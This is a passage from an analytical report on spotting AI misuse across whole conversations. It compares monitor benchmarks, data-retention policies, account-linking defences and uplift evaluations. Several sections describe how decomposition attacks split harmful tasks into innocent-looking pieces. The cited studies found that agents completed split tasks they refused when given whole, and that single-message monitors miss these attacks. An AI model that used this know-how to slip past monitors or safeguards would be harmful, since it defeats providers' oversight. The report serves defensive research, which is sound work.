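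The measure that Scheffler and colleagues propose does capture selection, because it compares how long a program must be to produce the whole later work with and without access to the original. Suppose a rival wants to print the same forty restaurants that the editor picked out of two thousand. If he has a complete directory but not her guide, he needs about 280 bits of program to specify which forty to print. With her guide he needs almost none. Those 280 bits are her contribution, and they remain even when all the facts are treated as background. Scheffler and colleagues make the same point about novels. Access to a dictionary does not make the program for a novel short, because specifying each word by its place in the dictionary takes 19 or 20 bits, while good compression needs about 12.

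This works only if the background is harmless. Scheffler and colleagues warn that a defendant could ask the court to treat two strings of apparently random symbols as freely available, when adding them together produces the disputed work. Each string is meaningless alone, like the two digits in the earlier example, but with both in the background, little more is needed to produce the work. They rely on the opposing side to object. A provider that decides for itself what counts as freely available has no opposing side, so it would have to check for such combinations itself.

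It also matters who did the selecting. If the pupil asked the service for an outline, one of its answers contains the selection, and a reviewer can score that answer separately. If she worked out the outline herself and asked only for facts, the selection was hers and the service should not be held responsible for it. The case is harder when the service picks a few useful facts from many for each answer and no single choice seems significant. The separate scores may then be close to zero even though the total help is large.

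Anthropic's draft partly allows for combinations. Reviewers can raise a jailbreak's level above the calculated one when it links with other known jailbreaks and the combined risk is "materially worse". They cannot lower it. But the four axes apply to one technique at a time, so somebody has to notice the link before reviewers can raise the level.

The copyright version is a poor guide to AI misuse in how it treats time. Copyright law gives no credit for labour alone, so Scheffler and colleagues deliberately count only the logarithm of running time. A program that takes a thousand times longer adds only ten bits. For an attacker, that might be the difference between an afternoon's work and several months', and a model that saves him that time by collecting public information has helped him even if every piece was freely available. Anthropic's scale does count speed, since a jailbreak that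 significantly accelerates experts can get the top score for capability gain.

A piece should therefore not score zero just because it is public. A reviewer also has to consider how long this person would have taken to find it, recognise that it mattered and fit it to the others. When the answers depend on one another, the reviewer cannot work this out from their separate scores. The direct way to find out is to give some people all the answers and others only public sources, as human uplift trials do, and compare what they produce.

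## Whether a wider view catches more misuse, and at what cost

Experiments can settle part of the disagreement between piecewise and whole-record judgement. A monitor is a second system, such as a safety classifier, that reads an interaction and scores how suspicious it looks. Researchers can give one monitor a single message and another the whole conversation, then count how many attacks and how many harmless conversations each one flags. Several groups ran such tests in 2026 and mostly found that the wider view catches more misuse, but often at false-positive rates that no large service could accept.

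### One message against the whole conversation

The most direct comparison comes from Pramod and colleagues, who built a benchmark of about 6,200 conversations between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools. It includes 582 harmful tasks split into pieces, a harder set of 582 longer conversations based on the same tasks, and 583 harmless controls, which are ordinary jobs that also take several steps. For both kinds of task, the researchers started with a list of user requests and had one model, Gemma 4 26B, write the agent's replies and the tools' results. In the main set, harmful conversations average 30 messages and harmless ones 28, so length does little to help a monitor tell them apart.

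Another 1,644 conversations copy a harmful one up to some point, where the agent refuses to continue. The remaining 2,828 concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Three use ready-made safety classifiers, and the other 14 are general language models with various instructions. Most of the comparison rests on three of those 14, which score messages from 1 (harmless) to 10 (clearly malicious):

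- The *one-message monitor* reads only the agent's latest message and rates the action in it.
- The *intent monitor* reads the whole conversation so far and rates the overall intention behind the tasks.
- The *action monitor* reads the same history but rates only the agent's latest action.

To compare monitors without fixing a threshold for flagging, researchers use a measure called AUC:

AUC = *P*(*s*_harmful > *s*_harmless) + ½ *P*(*s*_harmful = *s*_harmless)

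Here *s* is the monitor's highest score at any point in a conversation. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

On decomposition attacks, the intent monitor scored 0.033 to 0.089 higher than the one-message monitor with all nine models that ran both. The table shows five of the nine. "Caught" is the share of harmful conversations flagged when the threshold is set to flag at most 10% of harmless ones.

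| Model | AUC, one message | AUC, whole history | Caught, one message | Caught, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.877 | 0.966 | 35% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.904 | 0.968 | 79% | 93% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.909 | 0.961 | 81% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.930 | 0.963 | 84% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.935 | 0.968 | 90% | 97% |

The one-message monitors were already strong, with AUCs from 0.863 to 0.935, so adding the history left limited room for improvement. But a small gain in AUC can mean far fewer missed attacks. With the history, the GPT-5.6 Luna monitor missed about 3% of harmful conversations instead of 10%.

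Some of the intent monitor's gain comes from rating the whole plan, whereas the one-message monitor rates a single action. The action monitor is a fairer comparison because it also rates a single action, but with the history. Its lead in AUC over the one-message monitor is smaller, between 0.023 and 0.066, but also holds for all nine models.

Access to the conversation history can also make up for a weaker model. Qwen3.5 2B, the smallest model tested, reached an AUC of 0.941 when it read the whole conversation. That is slightly above the best result from reading only one message, which the much more capable GPT-5.6 Luna achieved.

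Whether a monitor is asked to judge intent or actions matters more for prompt injection. With Gemma, the intent monitor's AUC fell to 0.521, barely better than guessing, while the action monitor reached 0.985. Every conversation in that part of the benchmark contains a malicious instruction, even when the agent ignores it. The intent monitor reacted to the instruction and gave 63% of the harmless conversations the top score. A provider that gives a monitor more to read therefore also has to decide what the monitor should judge.

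### When no single piece looks harmful

One-message monitors probably did well because many of the harmful conversations contain a step that reveals the harm. An AI model that labelled the 1,164 harmful decomposition conversations found at least one concretely harmful action in 1,059 of them. The formal definition allows such actions, since it requires only that no single request achieves the goal.

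*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) sets a stricter test with DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, in categories such as financial crime and tampering with audit records. A language model split each task into pieces, six on average. The researchers showed the pieces one at a time, without the rest of the task, to three safety classifiers, which labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of them harmless. Human judgements agreed with each classifier on at least 94% of a sample of 150 pieces.

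If a classifier flags 3% of pieces, and its chances of flagging each one are independent, it will flag at least one piece in a six-piece task with probability

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

Piecewise judgement thus gets six chances to catch the task and still misses it about five times in six.

The agents themselves did no better. Kothamasu and colleagues gave seven agents each task whole and then in pieces, clearing the conversation history between pieces. Six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks, but when given the pieces, they refused something in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks. The share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused fewer of the whole tasks, and its completions rose from 16% to 32%. When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake, not because it refused.

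As a baseline, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small model whose safety training had been removed. It refused none of them but could not complete any, so a weak model without safeguards was no substitute for the stronger agents.

DecompBench shows how badly piecewise judgement can fail, but it does not show that whole-record judgement would succeed, because it tests no monitor that can read all the pieces together. Its tasks are also all harmful, so it cannot measure such a monitor's false-positive rate. The Oxford results show a modest gain from history when some piece is suspicious by itself. The gain could be much larger when no piece is suspicious, because a monitor that reads only one message then has almost no evidence of misuse, but neither benchmark measures that gain.

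### Flags at the wrong moment

A monitor can recognise an attack but flag it too late to stop it, or so early that it interrupts work that is still harmless. Timing received less attention in earlier tests. The Oxford tasks come from DecomposedHarm, a dataset Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 along with a sequential monitor. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, the monitor reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability of harmful intent after each one, and halts the conversation if the estimate passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues tried ten models as the monitor and found that a small one with well-designed instructions could beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost.

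In scoring these monitors, Chen and colleagues gave credit for any flag up to the request that put the harmful goal within reach. A monitor that flagged the very first request in a harmful conversation got full marks, even if nothing in that request was suspicious. The Oxford group therefore also marked the point at which a flag starts to be justified. It calls the interval between the two marks the harm window:

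*W* = [*E*, *O*_exec]

*E* is the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful, and *O*_exec is the action that carries out the final goal. Suppose a pupil gets an AI agent to hand in a classmate's essay as her own. The agent looks up the deadline in message 5, says in message 12 that it will open the classmate's account without permission (*E*), and submits the essay in message 21 (*O*_exec). The harm window runs from message 12 to message 21, so a flag at message 5 is too early and one at message 25 is too late. In the benchmark's decomposition attacks, the median window is ten messages long.

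Timing changes the ranking of the monitors. These results are for Gemma, on the main and harder sets together:

| Monitor | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 78% | 33% |
| Whole history, rates intent | 96% | 17% |
| Whole history, rates latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Whole history, rates extracted quotes | 93% | 50% |

The last monitor calls the model twice, first to pick out suspicious quotes from the history and then to rate those quotes without the rest of the history.

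The intent monitor flagged the most attacks but had the worst timing. Nearly all of its badly timed flags came too early, many by only one message. It often flagged the user's request, but the window opens when the agent agrees to it. Counting only the monitor's scores for the agent's messages raised the share inside the window from 17% to 41%.

The percentages in the last column are also inflated, because the researchers picked the threshold that gave each monitor its best timing. When they set thresholds on a separate group of harmless conversations, the action monitor's score fell from 43% to 21%, below the one-message monitor's, which stayed at 33%. With another model, Qwen3.6 27B, the action monitor kept a small lead. The wider view clearly helps a monitor recognise an attack, but these results are little evidence that it helps the monitor pick the right moment.

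The researchers examined 21 early flags and found that 18 fell on preparation for a harmful act, which their labels deliberately exclude. Two more fell on steps that were already harmful, and only one had no basis. For a provider that wants to prevent harm, a warning during preparation may be the most useful kind. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of hostile conversations, found that the shape of a conversation showed signs of an attack within the first two or three turns. A classifier that looked for harmful content did no better than chance without the final turns. But honest users also draft documents and look people up, so a provider that acts on preparation will interrupt some of them.

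Another drawback is that the monitors flagged conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The one-message monitor flagged between 3% and 32% of these conversations, depending on the model, the action monitor 28% to 58%, and the intent monitor 82% to 99%. The intent monitor often treated the refusal itself as evidence, since a message that declines to help with fraud confirms that someone asked for it. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. That is reasonable for a monitor that blocks conversations, but a reviewer looking for accounts that attempt misuse might want to see these conversations.

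### From synthetic conversations to real ones

The Oxford conversations are synthetic. One model wrote every reply and tool result, and the researchers gave it the harmful goal so that it would interpret the requests correctly. This could have left clues for the monitors. To check, the researchers regenerated 50 harmful conversations without revealing the goal, and the intent monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 originally. This makes it unlikely that revealing the goal helped the monitor much, but it does not show how well the monitors would work with real users, who change the subject, make jokes and paste in half-finished work.

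In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found that a detector of unsafe requests performed much worse when the harmless conversations in the test came from real users. The detector compares a request's effect on a model's internal calculations with the typical effect of unsafe requests. Its AUC for distinguishing 537 human-written jailbreak conversations from harmless ones was 0.98 with 183 synthetic harmless conversations, but 0.76 with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A threshold that worked on the synthetic conversations wrongly flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

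More history also made this detector worse on real traffic. It did best when it scored one user message at a time, apparently because harmless text diluted the signal from the few unsafe messages. On a second model, reading the full history worked best, but the detector did little better than guessing. These were jailbreaks, not pure decomposition attacks, and the synthetic conversations were shorter and tidier. Still, the result shows that extra context helps only when the monitor is able to use it.

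Conversation length can mislead researchers too. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, point out that in one widely available dataset every harmful conversation has three user turns and every harmless one has a single turn, so a program that only counts turns would get a perfect score. They built a set in which harmful conversations and their harmless counterparts all have eight user turns, and trained a small monitor on a reworded version of it. On 972 conversations from people, also matched for length, the monitor's AUC was 0.919. The synthetic test did not distinguish between two existing safety classifiers, which both scored close to 1, but on the human conversations one scored 0.997 and the other 0.695.

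### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Some conversations become more harmful as they continue, even when nobody has split a task into innocent pieces. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model press another to answer a harmful request, using three open models and two requests. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at first to 15–44% after about a hundred messages. Testing only the first reply can therefore be misleading, but this result does not by itself favour judging the whole record. A safety classifier labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, so many of the failures were bad answers that checking each reply separately could have blocked.

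*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) studied conversations in which a model's help accumulates over several steps. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful help in 10% of 132 malicious scenarios when a simulated user asked for everything at once, and in 86% when the user worked through a plan step by step. For GPT-5-mini, the rate rose from zero to 14%.

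The researchers then added safeguards, all of which could read the full conversation. They also ran 146 harmless scenarios, some of which deliberately sound sensitive, to see how often each safeguard led the model to refuse without good reason. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results included:

| Safeguard | Harmful help in malicious scenarios | Refusals in harmless scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 9% |
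| Llama Guard 3, reading requests | 61% | 22% |
| GPT-oss-safeguard, reading requests | 30% | 55% |
| TrajSafe | 10% | 12% |

Guo and colleagues trained their own monitor, TrajSafe, on whole conversations and rewarded it for preventing harm while not intervening in harmless ones. It can direct the model to refuse, ask what the user intends, or steer towards a safer version of the task. All three safeguards had the same conversation history, so the large differences between them must come from how they used it. The existing classifiers stopped more harm only by refusing many more honest users, while TrajSafe largely avoided that trade-off. However, both training and testing used simulated users, and 12% is still a high refusal rate for harmless requests.

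Reading the history also takes computing power. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads everything after each new message reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages, more than 15 times as many as one that reads each message once. A monitor can avoid this by keeping a running summary. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small probe that scores every token and updates a fixed-size memory of what came before. In one test, with an extra processor for the probe, the system's output slowed by only 0.6%.

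The researchers trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages from agents' work to identify where in a conversation harm occurs. With both monitors set to flag at most 5% of a group of difficult harmless conversations, the probe caught 93% of harmful passages, compared with 73% for a language model that read the text. The monitors differ in their inputs as well as in how they retain information, so memory may account for only part of the gap. But the result does show that a monitor can track a long conversation with little computation.

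### A million harmless conversations

The table applies four of these false-positive rates to a million harmless conversations to show their effect at the scale of a large service. The last column gives the chance that an honest user with 20 conversations gets at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

| False-positive rate | False flags per million | Honest user flagged at least once |
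|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 88% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 64% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 18% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1% |

The main Oxford results use the 10% rate. Suppose the service also has 1,000 harmful conversations. With Gemma, the one-message monitor would catch 784 of them and the intent monitor 956, each with up to 100,000 false alarms. The wider view would therefore catch 172 more attacks with the same number of false alarms, but fewer than one in a hundred of the intent monitor's flags would be correct. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, about 91% would be correct, so a benchmark can make a monitor look far more precise than it would be in use.

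Results at 10% can therefore show which monitor is better at that rate, but not that it would also be better at a stricter rate or that any monitor is ready to block users. Pramod and colleagues report that at 2%, most of their main monitors had no usable threshold with Gemma. If a monitor gives 3% of harmless conversations the top score of 10, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least those 3%, which is already above the 2% limit.

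The benchmark is also too small to test the false-positive rates a large service needs, because it has only 525 harmless decomposition controls for evaluation. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would flag about 0.26 of them on average. Even if a monitor flagged none, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 0.6%, or 6,000 false flags per million harmless conversations.

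Anthropic's two-stage exchange classifier would have refused about 0.05% of real queries, so rates this low are possible, at least for a narrow subject. A monitor with a 10% false-positive rate could serve as the first stage of such a system, but the second monitor would have to clear 99.5% of its 100,000 false alarms to reduce them to 500. If the second monitor also recognised 90% of the attacks that reached it, the pair would catch about 860 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. Pramod and colleagues did not combine their monitors, so their results don't show whether any pair could do this for decomposition attacks.

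## Whether a provider can see the whole

In the benchmarks, each monitor read a complete conversation. A real provider has to assemble the record itself and often has only some of the pieces. Even a perfect monitor cannot recognise a harmful task when too many of its pieces are missing.

### What breaks up the record

Requests split across separate sessions are the easiest to put back together. The tutoring service can join the pupil's Monday and Thursday sessions if it stored both under her account. Hierarchical summarization shortens even a very long history enough for a model to read.

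Accounts cause more trouble because one person may have several, and many people may share one. Sharing is normal in business. The tutoring service runs on another company's model, and that company may see the whole service as a single customer. Anthropic suggests that its business customers assign an ID to each of their users, but lets them choose whether to pass the IDs on. It asks them to scramble any IDs they share, to protect the users' privacy.

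Sun and colleagues point out that a provider may miss an attack if it splits one attacker's requests between records, and may see an attack that never happened if it merges the requests of unrelated honest users. Suppose 700 pupils each ask one of the seven questions about Rome, with 100 pupils asking each question. If the tutoring service passes on no IDs, the developer receives the pieces of 100 essays in a single stream, although no pupil got more than one piece.

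Some pieces never reach the provider. If a pupil gets her outline from one company's chatbot and her paragraphs from another's, each company has only part of the record. She may also run a model on her own laptop, and no company has a record of what she does there.

Finally, the provider may have agreed to a zero data retention contract, which requires it to discard the customer's prompts and the model's answers as soon as it delivers each answer. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but cannot compare it with earlier ones.

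Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results from its safety classifiers and, according to its *API and data retention*, may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. These exceptions help little against a pure decomposition attack. If no piece sets off a classifier, the provider has only a list of clean results, without the text that would show how the pieces fit together.

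### The 2026 dispute over retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, including other companies' clouds. The rule affected organisations that had arranged for zero retention, but not individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

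Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its examples included persistent attempts to get past the safeguards, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. It said it had to keep prompts and answers long enough to analyse them together to find these attacks.

The policy also bars Anthropic employees from reading the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

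Many business customers were unhappy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned companies that the rule overrode their existing zero-retention agreements, with no way to opt out. They could keep those terms only by using older models. Security analysts at Securosis objected to how the rule worked on Bedrock, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to sell access to models. At launch, AWS told customers that using the new models would send their data outside AWS's security boundary. Anthropic's policy now states that data from Bedrock stays with AWS.

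On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative for businesses called Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff see the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies' policies as a direct contrast, but OpenAI accepted Anthropic's main premise that harmful intentions sometimes become clear only when several interactions are viewed together.

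On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic reported that these companies generally saw the security value of keeping data, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model if that meant letting the provider keep their data. Strict rules often govern who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or information that could move a share price. A company that lets another firm hold its data may also have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts.

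Large American banks took part through an industry group, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk. The group's president said that eight members had worked with Anthropic to define who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Anthropic published his or her statement with its announcement, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quoted it. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to listen. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the company earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing for an expected stock market listing.

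Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works in three steps:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic, meaning the most recent stretch of it. They look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login details.
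3. The systems send any flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

A public beta followed in late November. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that each flag arrives as a "Safety Case" that contains neither prompts nor answers. On Bedrock and on one version of Google's service, the cloud company runs the safeguards itself, so the data never leaves its systems.

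The June rule is still the default, but Anthropic has softened it for large customers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to all six versions of Fable and Mythos from 5 to 5.2. Eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero retention until they move to the new system. That grace period ends on 31 December 2026 for Bedrock customers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

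### Who holds the data, who judges and who acts

The arrangements differ less in what the software reads than in who controls the record and who responds to a flag:

| Arrangement | Who holds the record | Who judges it | Who acts on a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | Automated systems, then sometimes approved reviewers | The provider |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud company, then the customer's staff | The customer |
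| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI with keys that only the customer holds | OpenAI's automated systems | OpenAI can enforce its rules; the customer can investigate and appeal |

OpenAI was still developing the option to store data on its own servers when it published its post. Its developer documentation now lists Private Safety Processing among the data controls for business customers.

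In both newer systems, the customer's keys prevent the provider's employees from seeing the content, but the monitoring software still has to read it. This may satisfy a company that objects to people outside the firm seeing its documents, but it will not satisfy one that objects to any outside analysis of them.

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose login details have been stolen wants to know, and its staff can check a flag against their own records. Sending flags works badly when the people receiving them are responsible for the misuse. Anthropic's checks on individual requests still apply, but a decomposition attack consists of requests that pass those checks. This risk is probably small among heavily regulated banks and hospitals, and would grow if Anthropic opened the system to customers it knew less well.

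OpenAI can still act on an alert, but it receives only the alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert. If OpenAI suspends an account on that basis, its staff will not have read the conversations that led to the suspension. An honest customer can clear its name by sharing them, but it then gives up some of the privacy it signed up for. Under Anthropic's older procedure, a reviewer could read the evidence before the company banned anyone.

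### The case for connecting activity and the case against

Stolen login details are one reason a provider would want to connect requests. A thief using a bank's account may make only requests that the bank's own programmers would make. The provider then has to spot the thief by a change in the account's behaviour, which it can detect only if it knows what the account did before. Pogorelec also cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next, so no single session showed the whole operation.

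Connected records can also reveal when an agent goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. The action may look ordinary by itself, so the monitor needs the earlier instruction to detect the problem.

OpenAI's agreement strengthens Anthropic's argument, because OpenAI was competing for customers who disliked retention and could have told them that checking each request separately was enough. The examples show that connecting the record has a real benefit, but neither company's announcement counts the attacks that only the connected record exposed, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

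The privacy objection begins with storage, because someone can steal a stored conversation or a court can order a company to hand it over. Deleting the conversation prevents both. Moving the record to the customer's cloud removes one copy from the provider's control, but a customer that previously kept nothing now has an archive to protect.

Connecting the conversations creates a further privacy problem, because a system that can recognise a harmful project from harmless-looking pieces can also recognise a confidential one. Suppose a bank's analysts ask a model about one company's debts, then about competition law in that company's industry, and then about the prices of recent takeovers. Each question is routine, but together they suggest that a client is planning a bid. Both companies reduce this danger by limiting what their systems report, but customers have to trust that the limits work.

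The compromise also helps companies more than individuals. PYMNTS reports that the June policy still applies to subscribers outside the enterprise programme, so a doctor or lawyer with a personal subscription cannot move the record to her own cloud account. At a large company, the change means the employer receives the flags. Some employees may prefer this to review by strangers, but a mistaken flag can do more damage when it goes to the person's boss.

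Neither announcement gives a false-positive rate or an estimate of how many attacks the system misses. Customers therefore cannot tell how much work to expect, since even a low false-positive rate produces many false flags on heavy traffic. Anthropic also did not say how long its rolling window is. A longer window lets the system connect more parts of a slow-moving project, but requires keeping and analysing more of everyone's work.

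These error rates may be hard for providers to measure. Someone has to read the conversation to learn whether a flag was correct, and in both systems only the customer's staff can do that unless the customer shares it. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic also cannot use the content to train its classifiers, so mistakes that customers discover may not lead to better monitoring. Customers could partly fix this by reporting how many flags they confirmed and dismissed, without revealing any conversations, but those totals would leave out unflagged attacks.

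### Accounts that a provider cannot connect

Even a provider that kept every conversation forever would still have to work out which accounts belong together. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues proved that a provider cannot tell from requests alone whether accounts with no known connection are sharing their answers. For example, two pupils who each write half an essay and swap halves can leave the same records as two pupils who have never met.

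The proof does not show how often such sharing happens. Public data do not show who shares answers or reliably show which accounts belong to the same person, so the researchers tested defences on 91 synthetic programming tasks and on matching honest requests that they constructed. They say that anyone who claims a whole-record defence works should report which requests it groups together and why that grouping should match the people who receive the answers. The test should also include honest users who ask for the same things as attackers, since a defence may otherwise look successful just by blocking everyone who asks.

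Sun and colleagues list several sources of evidence that providers can look for outside the requests, including reliable identity. If the tutoring service checks a school ID before opening an account, it can link all of one pupil's requests. It still cannot tell whether she swaps answers with a friend, and the check does not help if someone steals her login.

Identity checks mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and 2% of honest users lack the right documents. A million honest users would then spend about 167,000 hours on checks, and 20,000 of them would be shut out. Others would stay away because they do not want their name attached to questions about an illness, a debt or a violent partner. The provider would also hold a list linking real names to private questions, and a leak of that list would be more dangerous than a leak of the names or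 the questions alone.

Privacy-preserving credentials could avoid some of this. A trusted body, such as a school, checks who the pupil is and issues a digital credential. She can then prove to the tutoring service that she is an enrolled pupil without revealing which one. If the credential also gives her the same pseudonym each time she uses the service, the service can link her requests without learning her name. But this would still exclude people without documents, and someone has to decide which bodies to trust.

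A provider can also make extra accounts more expensive or less useful by charging for access, limiting how many requests each account may send, or giving more freedom to accounts with a long record of good behaviour. But a fee that a well-funded attacker can easily pay may exclude a student. Request limits fall hardest on honest users who send many requests, like the pupil with sixty questions about spelling and dates. Relying on reputation makes every newcomer a little suspect, including a pupil who has just changed schools.

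With authorised access, the provider no longer has to infer a person's purpose from her requests. Sun and colleagues call it scoped authorisation, which means permission for a particular kind of work. A security tester might show that a hospital has hired her to examine its network, and the provider would then let the model help with only that network. Providers can also restrict what the model's tools can do, for example by running its code only in an isolated test environment. Both measures can work even if the provider doesn't know everyone an attacker is working with, as long as the attacker needs the restricted capability.

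These restrictions can be narrow. A provider could require authorisation for writing exploits without affecting people who want help with homework, recipes or spreadsheets, so most users would find this less intrusive than an identity check on every account. The burden falls on people who do legitimate work in the restricted fields, especially those without an employer to vouch for them. A large security company can assign someone to complete the application, but a student who finds a flaw in her university's website may have no client, no contract and nobody to sign the form.

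## How uplift evaluations should combine partial help

Whether that student should need someone to vouch for her depends partly on how much the model would help an attacker. AI companies estimate this with uplift evaluations, whose designers face much the same choice as safeguard designers. Evaluators can score each step of a harmful task separately, or test whether people finish the whole task more often with a model than without one. Scoring steps is cheaper and shows where the help comes from. But serious harm usually requires a finished task, and step scores alone do not show how many people would finish.

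### Four steps and a bottleneck

Suppose a task has four steps and a person has to succeed at all of them. Without a model, people succeed at each step 50% of the time, and with a model 80% of the time. An evaluator who averages the step scores will report that the model makes people 1.6 times as successful. But if the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of the four chances, as it is for an attacker who needs every piece of a task:

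without the model: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

with the model: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

Finishing becomes 6.6 times as likely, so the average badly understates the help.

Now suppose people succeed at the fourth step only 5% of the time, with or without the model. The average still rises 1.6 times, but the chance of finishing with the model is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05, which is under 3%. A later model might then improve only the fourth step:

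| What the model improves | Average step score | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| All four steps, from 50% to 80% | 50% to 80% (1.6 times) | 6% to 41% (6.6 times) |
| Three steps, from 50% to 80%; the fourth stays at 5% | 39% to 61% (1.6 times) | 0.6% to 2.6% (4.1 times) |
| Only the fourth step, from 5% to 80%; the others are already at 80% | 61% to 80% (1.3 times) | 2.6% to 41% (16 times) |

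An evaluator who compares only the average gains cannot distinguish a model that gets 41% of people to the end from one that gets fewer than 3% there. She would also rate the model that fixes the bottleneck as the least helpful, even though it changes the chance of finishing the most. Ratios can mislead too, since a model can quadruple the chance of finishing and still leave it under 3%.

Real steps are seldom independent, because a careful person tends to do well at all of them. In the extreme case, the same people succeed at every step. Then 50% finish without the model and 80% with it, and the average gain of 1.6 is exactly right. When success at one step goes along with success at the others, the chance of finishing lies between these two cases:

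*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ ≤ *P*(finish) ≤ the smallest *p*

The upper limit holds regardless of how the steps are related. If only 5% of people get past one step, no amount of help with the other three will let more than 5% finish.

People can often try again, though. Someone with a 5% chance at each attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Repeating a step is useful only to someone who knows it failed, so a model that helps people notice their mistakes may add more than its score on any single step suggests.

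### Separate tasks on a computer

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such scores measure what the model knows, but not how much of that knowledge a novice can use. Two human studies published in February 2026 addressed this question and got very different results.

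In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the one that studied self-assessment, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten novices, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered written questions, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them usually did one longer task, either with models or without. People in the control condition could search the internet but not use AI. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

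The study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This number is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), and odds grow faster than accuracy. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times, which is still a large gain. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets, and they beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four sets that had an expert score.

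Most of these tasks were separate questions, so the result shows how much models help with pieces. The exception was a long design task with six parts that people did in order. Novices averaged 0.534 on it with models and 0.582 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The task had other peculiarities, so this is only weak evidence that help with pieces disappears when people have to put them together. The researchers gave all participants the key scientific paper, which removed a search that models might have helped with. They also mistakenly left a required item out of the instructions and had to drop three of the ten scoring criteria for the last part. Only about 15 people did the task, and the researchers report average scores but not how many people got all six parts right.

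### Eight weeks in a laboratory

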